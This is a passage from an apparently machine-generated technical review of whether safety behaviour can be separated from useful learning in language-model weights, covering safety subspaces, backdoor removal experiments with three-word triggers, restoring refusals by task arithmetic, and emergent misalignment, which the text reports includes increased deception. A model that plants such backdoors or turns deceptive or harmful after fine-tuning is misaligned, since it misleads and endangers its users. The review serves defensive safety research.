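which prevents it from changing the output along any of them. So SaLoRA keeps the part of an update outside its safety subspace, while Safe LoRA aims to keep the part inside.

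After fine-tuning on Alpaca with rank-16 adapters, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 23.7% of test prompts with ordinary LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. In a separate experiment on commonsense questions, SaLoRA was also more accurate than LoRA (62.9% against 59.2%). But SaLoRA uses the new task's data to set the adapters' starting values, and without this step it was less accurate than LoRA. The restriction itself therefore seems to make the new task harder to learn.

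SaLoRA's theory assumes some entanglement. Li, Si and colleagues prove that if ordinary prompts activate the safety-related weights, the gradients from ordinary training data are not orthogonal to those weights. Their method separates the two during training, so it doesn't require them to be separate in an already fine-tuned model.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions like Safe LoRA's are specific to safety. They used base and aligned versions of five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They fine-tuned all the weights of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA to get a useful update, and on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails to get a harmful one.

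Like Hsu and colleagues, they subtract the base weights from the aligned weights. They then decompose the difference and keep its $k$ strongest output directions, the columns of $U_k$. The matrix $P_k=U_kU_k^\top$ projects onto these directions and divides any update $\Delta$ into two parts:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{P_k\Delta}_{\text{parallel}}+\underbrace{(I-P_k)\Delta}_{\text{orthogonal}}$$

Adding only the parallel part to the aligned model shows what the leading alignment directions contribute. Adding only the orthogonal part shows what happens without them. The energy-kept ratio measures how much of the update lies in the subspace:

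$$\mathcal{E}_k=\frac{\lVert P_k\Delta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2}$$

There were two controls. "Random-K" picks $k$ of the alignment matrix's singular directions at random, and "Random" takes its directions from a random matrix.

For both harmful and useful updates, the energy kept rose in proportion to the number of directions, just as it did in the controls. Any half of the directions held about half the energy. Harmful updates did not have more energy in the leading directions than useful ones, as they should if those directions were specific to safety.

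The effects on behaviour varied more. The next table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept half the directions. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after useful fine-tuning, followed by harmfulness after harmful fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random half (Random-K) | Leading half | Full update |
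|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 53% / 1.78 | 55% / 1.92 | 61% / 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% / 1.47 | 64% / 1.62 | 65% / 1.81 | 72% / 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% / 1.30 | 74% / 1.53 | 76% / 1.66 | 81% / 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% / 2.80 | 23% / 3.37 | 25% / 3.51 | 36% / 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% / 1.74 | 25% / 2.09 | 26% / 2.61 | 30% / 3.41 |

The leading half had a greater effect than the random half in every model, for both useful and harmful updates. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in the weights has the most effect along the leading directions, and that these directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally.

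"Equally" is too strong, because the alignment directions may be somewhat more important for harmful updates than for useful ones. In Llama-2 7B, the leading half preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness and the random half preserved 21%. For mathematics, the figures were 60% and 50%. Averaged over the five models, the leading half's advantage was about 22 percentage points for harmfulness and 14 for mathematics. The mathematics figure is imprecise because the accuracies are rounded and the total gains are small.

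That would not help Safe LoRA, which aims to keep the part of an update that lies along these directions. In Llama-2 7B, a true projection onto the leading half left harmfulness at 2.61, well above the 1.74 before fine-tuning. Safe LoRA returned the same model to its original score. The two studies differ in their training and judges, but the shrinking effect of $C$ is a likely reason for the discrepancy.

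Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the test with directions that should be more specific to safety. They fine-tuned base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails and used that weight change in place of the alignment matrix. The pattern was similar, but these models were still not very safe. Llama-2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness after safety tuning, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official chat model. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the score only to 3.84, so different sets of directions could differ only slightly in their effect on it.

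The main result also held for a Llama-3.2 1B model that learned safety from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and for projections of single layers in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. In the two smaller Qwen models, projection barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. The differences in harmfulness therefore don't come from a general loss of ability or from the models refusing everything.

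### Removing directions from a mixed update

A defender is more likely to face an update that mixes useful and harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% unsafe answers, then removed the leading alignment directions from the update. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing these directions was worse than removing random ones, because it reduced accuracy more sharply without reducing harmfulness any faster.

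The tables for this experiment don't match that description. Their captions refer to parallel projection, and their values rise towards those of the fully fine-tuned model as the number of directions grows, whereas removing more directions should make them fall. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness rises from 1.58 with 1% of the directions to 1.92 with 99%, compared with 1.55 before fine-tuning and 2.16 with the full update. The tables therefore appear to show the effect of keeping directions.

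The paper has other inconsistencies. The main table and the appendix give different accuracies for Qwen-2.5 1.5B with the leading directions, and the main table's figures are identical to those for purely useful fine-tuning. For Llama-2 7B, six of the controls' harmfulness scores match the purely harmful experiment to two decimal places, although the training data differed. The conclusion about removal therefore rests on the paper's plots and text.

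The mixed data raised the harmfulness score by only 0.5 to 0.7 points in the three Qwen models, so a projection could change it by a few tenths at most. The tables include no error estimates. The averages also don't show how the harm is distributed. An increase of 0.6 could mean that 15% of answers went from completely safe to completely harmful, or that most answers became slightly worse. Llama-2 7B is more informative because its score rose more, from 1.74 to 3.08.

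### Which updates share directions

The leading alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look for safety. To search more widely, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another, using a measure called mode subspace overlap. For each update, they keep the strongest output directions that together hold a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the directions for two updates, and there are $k_1$ and $k_2$ of them, the overlap is

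$$\text{MSO}=\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one subspace contains the other. In a space with $d$ dimensions, random subspaces of dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$ have an average overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$.

For example, suppose a layer has four outputs. One update has the leading directions $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, and another has $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. Then

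$$Q_1^\top Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{MSO}=\frac{1^2+0.6^2}{2}=0.68$$

The random baseline is $2/4=0.5$, so this overlap is only moderately above chance. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the baseline would be about 0.0005, and an overlap of 0.68 would be far above chance.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared the useful update, the harmful update and the reversed alignment update, which turns an aligned model back into its base model. They expected that if a safety subspace existed, the harmful and reversed alignment updates would share it. All three pairs overlapped more than chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The harmful and reversed alignment updates did not overlap most in any layer of any model. When safety-tuned models replaced the aligned ones, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

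This is the study's most striking result, but the comparison is uneven. The useful and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's own, much longer training. Two useful updates, such as those for mathematics and code, might overlap just as much for the same reason. The measure also can't distinguish updates that reinforce each other from updates that oppose each other, because an update and its negative have the same subspace.

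Subspace overlap can also miss a small but important component of an update. If 99% of a harmful update's energy goes into directions that any fine-tuning would change, and the remaining 1% disables refusals, the leading directions will look like those of a useful update. Including weaker directions doesn't solve this, because both subspaces eventually fill the whole space and their overlap approaches 1.

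### Shared outputs, different inputs

A more basic limitation is that these tests examine output directions. (One sentence in the paper refers to the right singular vectors, which are input directions, but its formulas use the left ones.) Whether two updates interfere in the functional sense also depends on which inputs each one responds to. Consider a useful and a harmful update to the same layer:

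$$\Delta_{\text{useful}}=u\,v_1^\top,\qquad \Delta_{\text{harmful}}=u\,v_2^\top$$

The benign and harmful updates have the same output direction, $u$, so their overlap is 1. On an input $x$, the harmful update adds $u\,(v_2^\top x)$ to the layer's output. If $v_2^\top x=0$ for every benign input, subtracting the harmful update would not change the layer's output on those inputs. But a projection that removes $u$ deletes both updates, so accuracy and harmfulness fall together, as Ponkshe and colleagues observed.

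The two-weight backdoor from the theory section has a single output, so its clean and backdoor vectors share the only output direction, yet subtracting the backdoor's vector removed the backdoor exactly. The projection results are good evidence against defences that filter updates by their output directions, but much weaker evidence that no weight change could remove harmfulness selectively.

### The activation-space test

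Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether harmful and benign prompts produce different patterns inside a model, which could happen even if the corresponding weight updates overlap. They recorded hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: competition mathematics, BeaverTails, and ToxiGen, which contains toxic statements. They then measured the overlap between the leading directions of each set. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. The same was true when they used earlier tokens or replaced the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals.

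Harmful and benign hidden states can still be linearly separable when their subspaces overlap. Suppose every harmful prompt produces the hidden state $(z,\,0.1)$ and every benign one produces $(z,\,-0.1)$, where $z$ varies widely and has an average square of 1. The first coordinate holds 99% of the energy in both sets, so their leading directions are identical, but the sign of the second coordinate separates the sets perfectly.

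Other work suggests that such a separation exists. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) treats safety as linearly separable in the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat and describes changes to the model that disrupt the separation. Li, Si and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the same model's internal features to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, each paired with its response. The classifiers' accuracy dropped by more than 10% in every layer after LoRA fine-tuning, so the learned boundary did not stay in place.

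Ponkshe and colleagues accept that some directions in a given model's hidden states control refusal. They dispute the stronger claim that one stable subspace encodes only safety and can be edited in isolation. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) supports this distinction. Steering vectors are directions added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, and they can weaken refusals as a side effect. The directions responsible for this side effect had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 across three behaviours. Removing the average of these directions from a fourth steering vector did not fully restore safety, but removing a direction learned for that vector did.

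### The case for a separate safety subspace

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Ponkshe and colleagues. They trained chat models to refuse harmful requests, using only examples of such requests with safe responses. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA training reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from 18.3% to 0.45%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 53.5%, and accuracy on mathematics was almost unchanged. Training all the weights on the same data also stopped the jailbreaks, but MMLU accuracy fell to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

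To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the eight leading input directions of each safety update with those of the original weights. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA value is not far from chance, because random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016 and the reported figure is the largest of 64 comparisons. The original weights' leading directions also only roughly represent the model's abilities. LoRA updates for finance and code had higher similarities and reduced general performance more, which fits the explanation, but three updates can't establish it.

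Their measurements of hidden states are more relevant to functional separability. LoRA safety training changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it changed the hidden states less on benign prompts and more on jailbreaks, roughly as a disentangled update should. Refusal training applies to a distinct domain, harmful requests, while general harmfulness may not have one.

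The two studies are therefore compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, compared output directions and tried to remove harm from finished updates. Mou and colleagues found good separation when they added refusals with LoRA, but much worse with full fine-tuning. Their results don't show that a developer can later separate a harmful update from a useful one.

Another reply relies on the angle between whole task vectors. *AsFT* (2025) reports a cosine of about 0.0001 between the alignment direction and a harmful direction, compared with 0.001 for random directions, and proposes keeping fine-tuning close to the alignment direction. Both values are practically zero. More importantly, moving the weights a short way in the harmful direction quickly destroyed the model's safety, so being almost orthogonal to the alignment direction did not make the change safe.

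*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) looks at gradients instead. It finds that safety gradients lie in a low-dimensional subspace, while gradients for useful tasks spread over many more directions and conflict with the safety gradients. This agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues that safety and usefulness interact, but it suggests a different remedy. A developer could protect the compact safety subspace by re-estimating it at each training step.

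### Safety weights, neurons and layers

Other researchers look for safety in particular parts of the network instead of in directions. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a genuine safety region should be the same whichever harmful prompts a researcher uses to find it. They applied existing methods to ten sets of prompts and divided the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. They repeated the calculation after excluding components that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

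| Components | Overlap of ten regions | After excluding useful components |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, ranked by effect on loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, ranked by effect on output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| LoRA weights, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

For whole layers, they could not reproduce the published method's results. They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region.

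The overlaps in the middle column understate how consistent the methods are, because a component counts only if it appears in all ten regions. If each region independently included each member of a fixed core with a probability of 95%, the expected overlap would be about $0.95^{10}=0.60$. Ten random sets, each containing 1% of the weights, would have almost no overlap. The methods therefore do seem to find something consistent, except in Mistral's LoRA weights. The last column is stronger evidence for entanglement, because it shows that much of the consistent part also matters for ordinary instructions.

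### Changing the basis

Even if safety is spread over many weights, it might be concentrated in a different set of coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) attributes the apparent entanglement to features that each represent several concepts. It uses a sparse autoencoder to recover a safety subspace. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits hidden states into many features, each more specific than the original ones.

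Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, cite the evidence of entanglement and take it as a reason to change the coordinates of the weights. They collect the inputs to each layer on harmful prompts with safe refusals, and find the main directions $U$ of those inputs. They then write the layer's weights in the new coordinates:

$$\widetilde W=WU$$

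Each column of $\widetilde W$ controls the layer's response to one of these input directions. Kim and colleagues freeze the entries with the largest gradients on safety data and fine-tune the rest. These coordinates depend on the inputs that the layer receives from harmful prompts, unlike the output directions that Ponkshe and colleagues removed.

They compared the methods on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, using a score averaged over four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 53.84. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of the original weights reduced this to 33.95, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.43. Freezing only 10% in the new coordinates gave 14.67. The choice of linear coordinates evidently matters, so a failure in one set doesn't rule out success in another. But the comparison doesn't include accuracy on the new task, so we can't tell whether the new coordinates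 separate safety from useful learning or simply restrict both more tightly.

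## Subtracting harmful behaviour from language models

The projection tests filtered weight updates along chosen directions. A more direct test is to subtract a whole harmful vector from a language model and measure what else changes, but few studies do exactly that. Many instead remove the behaviour by further training, or compare directions in the model's activations (the internal signals that a prompt produces). Neither approach alone shows that the harm has a separate direction in the weights.

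### Toxic text in GPT-2

In an early version of the direct test, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. An automatic classifier then rated 1,000 texts from the edited model for toxicity. To look for side effects, they measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's next-token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

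| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtraction removed the harmful behaviour by changing the weights, and the comparison with a random vector shows that the direction of the change mattered. The rise in perplexity means the edited model gave correct tokens about 3% less probability on average. Gradient ascent did about as well as subtraction on backdoored CLIP models, but it left the language model unusable.

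The toxicity came from pre-training, so the subtraction did not undo an earlier fine-tuning run. The task vector may encode the style and subjects of online comments as well as their toxicity. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles would not show whether the model had become worse at writing informal comments. Subtracting a task vector obtained by fine-tuning on non-toxic comments would have been a useful control.

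### Backdoors with a fixed trigger

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour tied to a trigger, so it is clear which inputs should produce it. TBAR removed backdoors from CLIP by subtraction. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) instead removed backdoors from language models by further training, and tested whether removing one also disabled others.

Bouger and colleagues used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, and each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its sentiment positive or negative, and two changed the text to upper or lower case. The last two made the model output a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Gaperon's developers had planted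 its language backdoors during pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues planted the rest afterwards.

A backdoor was removed by training the model for 20 steps on web text. The trigger was inserted into 1% of the passages without changing the text that followed, so the model learned to ignore it. A control model trained on text without triggers kept its backdoors.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. In every model, the fixed-sentence backdoors persisted when other backdoors were removed, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both. Removing a backdoor from one stage of training can therefore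 weaken a backdoor from another stage.

The removal step reduced the models' ability only slightly. In five of the six models, MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the backdoored model's. In Llama-3.2-1B it fell by up to 2.1 points, but it fell by 2.5 points in the control.

Planting the backdoors reduced accuracy more, with Qwen3-8B falling from 74.7% to 70.0% on MMLU, although Bouger and colleagues write that all variants are within 0.5 points of the original models. They attribute such drops to the extra training on web text, because the control model shows them too. But the control started from the backdoored model, so it can't be used to separate the effect of the web text from that of the poisoned examples.

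### Is there a shared backdoor direction?

The fixed-sentence backdoors are evidence against one direction in the weights controlling every backdoor, because removing any backdoor should then have weakened them all. Bouger and colleagues also raise a simpler explanation for the transfer, that the model learns to ignore any group of three strange words. They tested a different kind of trigger by using ten owl emojis instead of words for the positive-sentiment backdoor. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. Results from a single pair of backdoors neither confirm nor rule out the simpler explanation.

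Their main evidence for a common mechanism is a similarity score in the activations, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). For each component $\ell$ of the network, they measure how far its activation on triggered prompts moves during a removal, and average this distance over prompts to get $\bar d^{(\ell)}$. For two removals $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_\ell\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

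Once removing one backdoor had produced shifts close to those from removing a second, the second usually stopped working. Pooled over backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

However, CASD measures how far each component moves but not in which direction, so two removals can have a low score even if they move activations in different directions. For example, if one removal moves an activation from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and another moves it from $(1,0)$ to $(0,-1)$, the cosine distance is 1 in both cases and CASD is zero, although the activations end at opposite points.

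The correlation may also be partly automatic. Bouger and colleagues measure activations at the end of a triggered prompt, just before the model responds. Any training that stops the model from answering in French is likely to change those activations in a similar way, so the similarity could be a result of the suppression instead of its cause. The correlation also depends on the distance measure. In Qwen3-8B, the average correlation within a single backdoor was 0.89 with cosine distance but only 0.43 with Euclidean distance.

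Ordinary language processing might explain some of the transfer. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaperon, which found that the attention heads responding to the language triggers largely overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. The French and German backdoors could then affect each other because both use these heads. If so, removing the backdoors might also harm the model's ordinary French, which the study's English benchmarks would not detect.

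### Restoring lost refusals

Lost refusals have a less distinct domain than a backdoor. Harmful requests share no fixed string of words, but a model can often recognise them. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning with a method called RESTA, short for "Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic". They assume that fine-tuning a safe chat model adds a useful change and subtracts some safety:

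$$\theta_{\text{ft}}=\theta_{\text{chat}}+\delta_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

RESTA adds $\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$ to compensate. To estimate the safety vector, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the chat model to comply with 100 harmful questions, which gave weights $\theta_{\text{harm}}$, and set $\delta_{\text{safe}}=\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{harm}}$. The repair is then

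$$\theta_{\text{ft}}+\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\gamma\,(\theta_{\text{harm}}-\theta_{\text{chat}})$$

The bracketed term on the right is an ordinary task vector for harmful compliance, so RESTA performs task negation in the weights, although the paper describes it as adding safety.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets and repaired each model with $\gamma=0.5$. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe, out of answers to 550 harmful questions from their CatQA dataset. The original chat model scored 2.2%. "Gain kept" is the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that remained after the repair, calculated from the paper's task scores.

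| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers, LoRA | Gain kept | Unsafe answers, all weights trained | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 36.0% → 15.0% | 78% | 28.9% → 7.1% | 100% |
| Hindi instructions | 21.2% → 6.2% | 86% | 8.0% → 1.3% | 97% |
| English instructions | 33.2% → 13.5% | 67% | 34.0% → 9.4% | 100% |
| Code | 46.4% → 20.9% | 71% | 27.0% → 3.9% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 31.1% → 10.5% | 100% | 12.9% → 1.8% | 105% |

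Subtraction removed about 65% of the added harmfulness from the LoRA models and 87% from the fully fine-tuned ones, while preserving most of the useful learning. Some of the losses are too small to interpret. On code, for example, the LoRA model solved only two fewer problems out of 164.

The 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from CatQA itself, so results on a separate dataset are more informative. On HarmfulQA, which covers different topics, the safety vector reduced unsafe answers from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 10.6% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The original chat model also scored 1.5%.

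The repair was less complete in other languages. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, it reduced the fully fine-tuned models' rate of unsafe answers from 45.5% to 24.1%, still above the original model's 10.2%. The vector from English questions thus seems to cover only part of the behaviour.

RESTA is good evidence that subtraction can remove much of the harm while preserving a new skill, even though projections onto alignment directions reduced useful and harmful learning together. A random vector of the same size would have been a valuable control, because fine-tuned models may lose harmful behaviour after any moderate disturbance. The task tests are ordinary problems in reasoning, code and mathematics, so they also wouldn't show whether the repaired models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

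*C-ΔΘ* (2026) later measured that side effect for a different kind of weight edit, which adds refusals for one category of harm at a time and changes only components that influence refusal. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edit for crime made the model refuse 84.6% of harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.6%. With the edit for legal harms, the model refused only 27.8% of harmful requests, yet refusals of harmless ones rose to 8.8%. None of the edits lowered accuracy on MMLU, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by at most 1.8 points.

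These results come from adding a behaviour in the weights, so they don't establish that a defender could remove one equally well. But they suggest that the effect of removal on benign behaviour depends on the category of harmful request. Harmful legal requests may look more like ordinary ones than requests for help with a crime do, which would make it harder to change how a model responds to them without also changing how it responds to ordinary requests.

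### Misalignment that spreads to unrelated prompts

Emergent misalignment is harder to fit into the idea of a domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Fine-tuning on secure code or on insecure code with an educational purpose did not have this effect.

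This contradicts weight disentanglement if the domain consists of coding requests, because the vector for insecure code should then have no effect on the model's answer to a question about a dinner party. If we enlarged the domain to include all prompts, it would overlap with the domain of every useful task, which disentanglement rules out. Subtraction might still work, but we could not predict what it changes from the training domain alone.

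Harmful behaviour tends to spread less to prompts that are unlike the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then scored the harmfulness of each model's answers to 822 general prompts. The further a prompt's activation in the original model was from the average for the training prompts, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the harmful fine-tuning.

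Distance predicts the answer to any one prompt less well than these correlations suggest, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Still, the pattern appeared across many layers. It suggests that the domain of the harmful fine-tuning has a gradual boundary, whereas disentanglement by definition requires a sharp one.

The form of the training data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Prompt format similarly affected the measured interference between benign task vectors.

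Other attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment in 2026 had mixed results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 datasets. Susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relation to model size. Deception increased most consistently, while changes in other behaviours differed from model to model. According to the paper, a single misalignment rate can make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour. The study used only one training run per combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

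*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it much more brittle than earlier reports implied. A few well-behaved examples seemed to erase it almost immediately, mostly because of differences in response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Similarity scores between LoRA weights also changed at some points in training, but these changes didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Anyone who tests a subtracted vector should therefore check that it encodes harmfulness rather than response length.

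### A shared direction in the activations

Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that emergent misalignment might depend on one internal direction, even if it spreads across domains. They subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones and used the difference as a "misalignment direction". *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarises two findings: independently fine-tuned models had similar directions, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. The evidence comes from both similarity scores and removal, but it concerns activations rather than weights.

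Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the training data. They report the following average cosine similarities across layers. For the last two rows, they rewrote the second dataset as code.

| Model | Training data | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
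| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Medical advice had more in common with unusual aesthetic tastes than with the same advice in code form, so the direction may partly encode conversational style.

Removing one model's direction also failed to reduce misalignment in another. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction from its activations reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. The low cosine is consistent with this failure but doesn't explain why misalignment increased. So a shared direction seems to exist within groups of similar datasets but not across all of them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise reports that, in synthetic tasks,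 one activation direction could induce misalignment but only partly reverse it.

A direction that controls a model's behaviour when applied to its activations may not do so when applied to its weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test of both. When the researchers removed a "persona" subspace from the activations during fine-tuning, the model did not become broadly misaligned, but it also failed to learn the narrow task, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero.

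They then removed the same subspace from the gradients of two sets of weight matrices. This barely changed broad misalignment, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an unfiltered run. The narrow task's score was 0.819. The researchers trained different matrices in each test, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, blocking a direction in a few weight updates evidently doesn't stop training from producing the same behaviour through other changes.

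### Diluting misalignment in the weights

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, worked directly with weight changes. They mixed a misaligned LoRA adapter with a second adapter:

$$\Delta W(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{harmful}}+\lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{other}}$$

They rescaled the second adapter to the same size as the first. The next table shows how much broad misalignment remained. When the second adapter was also misaligned, 100% means the average of the two adapters' own misalignment rates, weighted by $\lambda$.

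| Model | Second adapter | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=0.3$ | $\lambda=0.4$ | $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | benign | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | benign | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

One harmful adapter at half strength caused almost no broad misalignment, but two at half strength together caused nearly the full amount. Their effects on general questions evidently add up, even though one adapter was trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice. This doesn't require the adapters to share a direction in the weights, because in a linearised model two orthogonal vectors could each supply half of the change in the output.

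Dilution also reduced the broad misalignment more than the narrow harm. At $\lambda=0.4$, the Qwen model trained on medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. The narrow behaviour was significantly more durable in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly less durable in none. A developer who tests a merged model only on general questions could therefore conclude that it is safe when it still gives dangerous medical advice.

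Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to the adapter encoding the narrow behaviour more redundantly than the broad one. When they kept a random subset of an adapter's entries, the narrow behaviour survived better in all 30 comparisons. The same vector could still produce both behaviours, with the broad one needing a larger share of it to appear, so this result doesn't show that they have separate directions a defender could subtract.

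Mixing a harmful adapter with a benign one reduces misalignment by changing the weights, but it does not act only on the harmful behaviour. A random adapter reduced misalignment about as much as the benign one did, so much of the effect seems to come from shrinking the harmful adapter, which would also weaken any useful skill in it.

### Subtracting a trait

Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, is a more selective approach. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one set of weights from the other:

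$$\tau=\theta_+-\theta_-$$

Suppose $\theta_+=\theta_0+c+v$ and $\theta_-=\theta_0+c-v$, where $v$ encodes the trait and $c$ is everything the two runs have in common, such as the subject and length of the answers. Then $\theta_+-\theta_-=2v$, so $c$ cancels. The toxicity vector for GPT-2 did not have this correction.

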